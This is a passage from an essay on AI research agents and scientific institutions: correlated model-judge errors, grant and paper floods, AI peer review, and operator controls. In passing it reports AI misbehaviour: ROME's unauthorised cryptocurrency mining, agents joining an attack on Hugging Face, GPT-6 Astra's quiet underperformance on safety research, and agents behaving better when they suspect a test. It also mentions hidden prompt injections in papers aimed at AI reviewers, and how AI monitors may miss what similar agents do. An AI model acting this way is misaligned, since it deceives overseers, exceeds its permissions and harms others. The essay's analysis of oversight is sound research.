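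### Assigned work and short runs

A person set the problem or the subject in all of these cases. Sakana's developers chose the subfield, Alibaba's chose the training tasks, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose the theorems. Several of the worst episodes happened in tests or training, which use artificial tasks and strict scoring that working scientists rarely face. Behavior in ordinary use could therefore be better than this record suggests, or worse if models behave more carefully when a task looks like a test.

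The cases can't be used to estimate a rate of misconduct either, because they are only the ones that a company noticed and chose to publish. ROME's mining was discovered only because a firewall detected it.

None of the systems had its own research agenda or a budget it could increase by doing well. The longest of these largely autonomous runs, on Fermat's Last Theorem, lasted eleven days, whereas laboratory heads show how they treat money and rivals over many years of grants.

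## Where the analogy fails: copying and speed

An AI system that kept its own research agenda and budget for twenty years would still differ from a laboratory head in two ways. Its operator could run thousands of copies of it at once, and each copy could read, write and calculate far faster than a person. Human science was developed by people who could not be copied and who worked slowly, so nobody had to ask how much of its success depended on those limits.

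Research would remain unpredictable even if researchers could be copied or sped up. Ten thousand AI instances in 1905 would probably have foreseen the uses of relativity no better than one, though an operator whose instances are cheap to run can pursue more guesses that turn out wrong. But the case for free research also depends on three assumptions that copying or speed makes less likely to hold: that knowledge is dispersed, that researchers notice different openings, and that competent judges can keep up with the results.

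### What copies know

Two chemists in the same lab know different things because they had different teachers and have spent years on different experiments. New instances of the same model all know the same things and begin to differ only when they start work. An instance that watches a training run for a week learns things that no other instance knows, but its operator can then copy it along with its notes, or have a thousand other instances read its log, whereas a scientist needs years to teach her skills to a student.

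Mutual adjustment could therefore go much further among copies than among scientists, since copies could share every failed experiment. They would also have less to tell one another, because they start with the same knowledge and habits of thought. Törnberg adds that rapid exchange can spread an early mistake through a whole group, and cites formal models in which more communication sometimes leads scientists to agree too soon. He proposes that reviewers record their assessments before they see anyone else's.

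### Why a thousand judges may count as five

Agreement among scientists is good evidence partly because different scientists make different mistakes. Statisticians have a formula for how much evidence remains when the mistakes overlap:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always go wrong together. The formula comes from the variance of the judges' average error. If the judges are independent, their errors tend to cancel, and this variance is 1/n of a single judge's. If their errors are correlated, it is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single judge's, the same as for a smaller number of independent judges.

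| Number of judges | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

A thousand judges with a correlation of 0.2 count as about five independent judges. Adding a million more would make almost no difference, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is five here.

Correlations of this size are realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one. The majority vote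 was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Human judges also share errors, but fewer. Kohli estimates that ten people count as four to six independent judges on tests of this kind. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the right answers came from a human vote, so a reading that the models shared and most people rejected counted as a shared error. But on another test, where the right answers didn't come from a vote, the nine models still counted as only two independent judges.

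Mixing models from different companies may not restore independence. Kohli's panel was mixed, and its most closely correlated pair came from Anthropic and Google. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also found correlated errors across companies, using newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and the three together counted as 1.4 independent judges.

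Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models counted as 1.9 judges, and that adding five small, freely available ones raised this to 3.8, because strong and weak models tend to make different mistakes. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while a majority vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time. Using different models can restore some diversity, but at present much of it comes from models that are worse at the task.

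These experiments test how models judge short answers. Models might differ more in what they choose to study, but the limited evidence on that is not encouraging. For example, nearly all the methods that Anthropic's agents chose for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique.

Shared habits would also weaken Bush's statistical argument. Suppose copies of one model proposed all 500 long shots in the earlier example, in five groups of 100, with each group resting on a single idea that had a 1% chance of being right. The chance of any success would drop from about 99% to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The average number of successes would still be five, but there would usually be none and occasionally a hundred.

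### A shared tool and a narrower range of topics

Scientists who use AI already seem to crowd into similar subjects, although they aren't copies of one another. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, using a language model to identify the roughly 311,000 that used AI methods. They then placed every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how widely samples of papers spread out.

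Samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers. Scientists who built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less than scientists who built on the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic but pay little attention to each other. This is nearly the opposite of Polanyi's helpers, who watch each other fit pieces into a puzzle.

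Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and began leading projects 1.37 years sooner. Each scientist therefore has a strong reason to use AI even if the field becomes narrower. Hao and colleagues found that the crowding occurred in topics with plenty of data, where AI methods work best, and had little to do with funding priorities or how important a topic already was.

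The study can't fully establish that AI caused any of this. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, so they can hardly have narrowed science as a whole yet, and most of them used methods older than today's language models. Most importantly, people chose the topics. The finding is good evidence that a shared tool can draw people with different tastes towards the same problems. Instances of one model also share tastes, so they would probably converge on the same problems at least as much.

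### When a proposal costs $500

Time limits how many grants even the most eager human scientist can apply for. Suppose she works 2,000 hours a year and needs 100 hours to write a proposal. She can write at most 20 a year, and only if she does no research. If her time is worth $100 an hour, each proposal costs her $10,000, so applying for a $500,000 grant makes financial sense only when her chance of success is above 2%.

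Now suppose an AI system can write an equally good proposal for $500. (These figures are invented, though 100 hours is close to the average that von Hippel and von Hippel found.) The system gains on average whenever its chance of winning the $500,000 exceeds 0.1%. Even without greed or ambition, it would have reason to apply for almost everything if it had a use for the money and an operator who let it apply.

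If many operators reasoned this way, they would keep applying until there were 1,000 applications for every grant and the chance of success fell to 0.1%. Those applications would cost $500,000 in total, as much as the grant is worth. If reviewers spent ten hours on each, awarding a single grant would take five working years of expert time.

The proposals would also reveal less about the quality of the projects. Gross and Bergstrom's model relies on strong proposals being easier to write for better projects, which is no longer true if a system can write a strong proposal for any project. Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, argues that AI-assisted proposals already converge on the vocabulary, structure and citations that look fundable, whatever the depth of thought behind them. He gives no measurements, but the incentive to write this way is obvious.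 Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, warn that if funders also use AI naively to judge proposals, they may reward the ones that most resemble past research.

What a grant buys matters as much as the cost of applying for it. A laboratory head who wins a grant has to advertise a post, wait for someone to arrive and spend years training them. An operator of research AI can spend the money on computing and immediately run more copies, which are already trained. Suppose each proposal costs $500 and has a 0.2% chance of winning a $500,000 grant. An operator who spends $500,000 on 1,000 proposals will win two grants on average, worth $1 million in total. If the operator could spend that on 2,000 more proposals, its income would double with every round until the funder ran out of money or changed the rules.

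No sensible funder would let anyone spend a research grant this way, but it might struggle to tell whether it had paid for research or proposal writing, because the same instances can do both. In the Dutch grant programme, the advantage of one early win grew over eight years. A research AI could build a similar lead in a few funding rounds.

Funders have simple remedies. A $5,000 fee for each application would raise the break-even chance in this example from 0.1% to 1.1%, though it would also deter scientists with little money. A limit on the number of applications avoids that problem. The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, recently decided to cap how much any individual may submit, amid concern that AI is increasing the amount of low-quality work (Jones, 2026, *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*). A cap works only if the server or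 funder knows who is behind each submission.

A funder could instead use AI reviewers to handle a surge of AI proposals. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026) models a similar situation, but there the surge comes from human scientists protesting against political interference. Some refuse to review and others submit extra proposals, while the funding agency uses AI to fill the gap. Under the model's standard assumptions, there are more proposals than the agency can handle, even with as much AI review as it can deploy.

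Ray didn't fit his model to data, so it can't predict what a real agency would face. It is more useful for showing that an agency's capacity to process proposals and the public's trust in its decisions can fail separately. For example, an agency might use AI to clear its backlog and then find that nobody believed the results. The National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation currently prohibit AI in their peer review.

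### Half a million papers a year

Speed creates the same difficulty for journals. If 10,000 instances, about as many as there are in Research City, each wrote one paper a week, they would produce 520,000 papers a year. If each paper took 15 hours of reviewers' time, reviewing them all would take 7.8 million hours, which is full-time work for 3,900 people. One operator could start the instances in a day, but training 3,900 reviewers would take years.

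Much smaller increases are already straining peer review. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). The organisers tripled the committee that oversees reviewing to 28,000 people, so each member had fewer papers on average than before. They could do this because the papers had 75,000 human authors, many of whom could also review. Papers written by AI systems don't bring in new human reviewers.

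Elsewhere, journal submissions are surging while fewer people are willing to review them, according to Texas A&M University's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026). Hansen (2026) reports in *The Pressure Point* that publishers at the Frankfurt book fair gave a similar account. Hansen was writing for Silverchair, which sells software for handling submissions and so has an interest in the problem. Munger (2026), a journal editor, writes in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* that the crisis has gone from "impending" to "present". Within two months, reputable journals had sent him three papers that he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. Each time, he told the journal's editors that the authors had not properly disclosed this, and the editors declined to act.

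The problem began before AI contributed to it. Lovén points out that submissions to the main machine-learning conferences had grown several-fold over the past decade, and that reviewers often disagreed with one another long before language models could write a review. He worries that the effort needed to produce plausible work is falling faster than the effort needed to check it. If so, publication will become a weaker sign that a result is true, even if reviewers are as careful as ever.

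Many of the extra papers would be poor, at least for now. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents wrote two research papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, experts gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1. A reviewer complained that the writing was "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point that he could not tell what the agents had done. A specialist can need hours to reject a bad paper by an AI system, while a bad paper by a person is often easy to reject because the careless thinking comes with careless writing.

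### Conferences and journals with AI reviewers

If AI systems write the papers, they could also review them. Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, was the first conference to use AI for both. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Three models reviewed each of 253 complete papers. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 out of 6 went on to a human expert, and the organisers accepted 48.

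This saved human experts from having to review the other 174 papers. If AI reviewers screened out the same share of the half-million papers imagined above, the rest would still occupy about 1,200 full-time human reviewers. And if the models wrongly rejected an unusual idea, as the reviewers at the National Institutes of Health nearly did with Capecchi's, no expert would have seen the paper and been able to correct the mistake.

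The three reviewers differed widely. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer of the same paper suspected that the results were incomplete or cherry-picked. On the papers that experts also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 2.7 points, and GPT-5's by 0.9.

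The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48, much higher than the 0.14 that *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports for pairs of human reviewers at a leading machine-learning conference. The models may judge more consistently than people, or they may share more mistakes. Or the papers at Agents4Science may simply have varied more in quality, which makes agreement easier. The formula for judges needs the correlation between errors, so this correlation between scores can't go into it directly.

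The organisers' automatic checks also found that only about 44% of the papers had no references that looked invented. The checks caught two papers containing hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, but Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that AI reviewing tools in general remain vulnerable.

Papers in which AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. The accepted share implies about seven papers, though *The Denario project* (2025) reports five. People who guided their AI systems more closely generally did better, but one of the five received the maximum score even though the project's own system had produced it fully automatically, on a laptop with very little data.

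*aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a publishing platform where AI systems can submit a paper, receive reviews from other AI systems, revise and resubmit. Five models vote, and three votes are enough for acceptance. In a simulated trial, the panel accepted none of 84 research proposals at first, but 45% after revision. For complete papers, acceptances rose from one in ten to seven in ten.

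The votes were less varied than you would expect from a panel of five. DeepSeek V3 accepted nine of the ten original papers and all ten revised ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 rejected every paper both times. Their votes nearly always cancelled out, leaving the decision to the other three models, two of which came from OpenAI. It is also hard to tell how much the papers improved. The AI judges preferred the new versions to the old ones about 90% of the time or more, and every time when a letter explaining the changes was included. The letter may have persuaded them as much as the revisions did, as sometimes happens with human reviewers.

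### Sanctions and copies

Scientists who compete for resources face several restraints besides limited hours. Copying and speed affect them unequally:

| Restraint on scientists | What copying changes | What speed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Limited hours | More copies supply more hours | Each hour produces more papers and proposals |
| Reliance on colleagues | Copies can replace the people who might object | People have less time to notice a problem |
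| Reputation | A new instance can start with no record | Many papers may appear before anyone discredits the first |
| Rival laboratories | Rivals with the same model may miss the same errors | Rivals can check more claims but have more to check |
| Budgets set by others | Little, if the budget covers all the copies together | The money runs out sooner, so funders must check more often |
| Law | Only the operator can go to court or to prison | Courts may act long after the harm |
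| Retirement and death | Copies of an old model can run indefinitely | Companies replace models within months |
| Merton's norms | Every copy has the same scruples or lacks them | Little |

Of the controls on human scientists, budgets work best on research AI, as they did on the collider. The threat of dismissal or a damaged reputation is much weaker. A scientist who invents data risks her only career, but if an operator deletes an AI instance that has invented data, thousands of identical instances continue with the same goal. Punishment does little to deter a copy, so its behavior depends almost entirely on the model's values.

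Those values will also be much the same in every copy. Among a thousand laboratory heads, some have weak scruples, but others will notice and may report them. A thousand copies in the same situation are more likely to behave alike, as nearly all the agents that exchanged messages did during the attack on Hugging Face.

After star scientists died, newcomers from other laboratories brought different ideas into their fields. Replacing research AI models could have the same effect, and AI companies replace their models far more often than universities replace professors. But a new model usually comes from the same company as the old one, and it may learn from papers that the old one wrote. Jimenez and colleagues worry that false results could pass from one generation of models to the next through such papers.

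Törnberg therefore places responsibility on operators, who have names, money and legal duties. He also wants records of what each agent did and which model it used. Scientists have traditionally reviewed papers out of professional duty, which copies don't have, so he proposes that operators earn credits by providing adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. If each paper needed three reviews, an operator that submitted 520,000 papers would have to provide 1.56 million reviews.

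This would make an operator handle the reviewing work created by its own flood of papers, but it would not necessarily improve the reviews. Törnberg expects some operators to write superficial reviews or trade favours, and suggests reviewing the reviews. An operator might also review with the same model that writes its papers. Törnberg would therefore choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. The correlations between leading models suggest that using different families will help less than he hopes.

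Two of his other proposals would change what journals do. The first is to judge whether a result is sound separately from how much attention it deserves. Journals could then publish every sound result, including failed experiments and replications, and use importance only to rank them. The laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model had no such outlet for negative results. Publishing all of these would also give reviewers more to check. The second proposal is to treat publication as provisional. When someone showed that a result was wrong, the record would flag every later paper that relied on it, which is valuable when agents build on one another's papers within hours.

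### What still limits speed

AI doesn't speed up every part of research equally. Suppose a biology project takes 100 days, of which the scientists spend 20 on reading, analysis and writing and 80 on growing cells and measuring them. If AI did the reading, analysis and writing in an hour, the project would still take 80 days, so even a faster AI couldn't make it more than 1.25 times as fast.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader argument of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs sooner, while clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They want to know which parts of drug testing could safely go faster, perhaps with computer simulations, and don't treat the delay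 as a reason for complacency. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects.

Computing power is a limit too, since an operator that runs 10,000 instances has to pay for the processors they all need. But this limit is looser than the ones in biology, because an operator with enough money can rent more processors but can't make cells divide a hundred times faster. Speed therefore matters most in fields such as machine learning and mathematics. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and doesn't have to wait for reviewers when a program can check the proof.

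Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If the gap lasts, fast systems will mostly work through problems that people have already defined. The gap may not last, and the researchers plan to repeat their tests regularly as the models improve.

These limits slow discoveries more than they restrain resource seeking. A large telescope has the same number of clear nights whether astronomers submit 1,000 proposals or 100,000, though the people who allocate its time would have more proposals to read. If AI makes ideas plentiful while experiments stay slow, access to instruments will become more valuable, and both laboratories and AI systems will have more reason to compete for it.

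### Logs, resets and matched populations

Operators can control a research AI in ways that no university could control a scientist. They can record everything an instance reads and writes, return it to an earlier state, or retrain the model. Copying helps the operator when retraining works, because a single correction changes how every new copy behaves. A university that discovers fraud can dismiss one professor, but it can't remove the same weakness from all the others.

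Logs are less useful when agents work quickly. Someone who read one item a minute for eight hours a day would need about 146 days to read the 70,000 items that agents exchanged in five days around the Hugging Face attack. Operators therefore use AI to monitor AI, but a monitor built on a model similar to the agents' may overlook the same things they do. Retraining can also go wrong, as it apparently did when GPT-6 Astra's quiet failures on safety research grew during training.

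Copying does make it much easier to test how rules affect a scientific community. Nobody can run the same human community twice, once with anonymous review and once without, but researchers can do almost exactly that with AI agents. Törnberg proposes giving matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and computing power but different rules. For instance, one population might have to review in order to publish, while the other reviewed voluntarily. By varying several rules at once, researchers could also see which ones work well only in combination.

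Törnberg would measure how much the agents discover separately from whether they stay within their instructions, because a rule could improve one and harm the other. Researchers could test reviewers by planting papers with known errors and counting how many of the errors the reviewers found. MoltJournal, which Törnberg designed and runs, is meant to make such experiments practical. Its rules are in a numbered document that programs can read, and it keeps a public log of every decision.

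This is a better way to learn about research AI than reasoning from the history of laboratories, but agents that suspect a test may behave unusually well, and a result about one model may not hold for the next. A trial would also have to run for a long time to show how agents treat influence that builds up slowly, although fast agents could complete years' worth of grant rounds in weeks if the experiments were also quick.

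An operator who wipes each instance after every task prevents any of them from building up influence or pursuing plans of its own. But wiping an instance's memory of its earlier work also removes its sense of what to try next, which was the best reason for giving it freedom. The operator could pass its notes to the next instance, which would preserve some of the knowledge, along with any plans in the notes.
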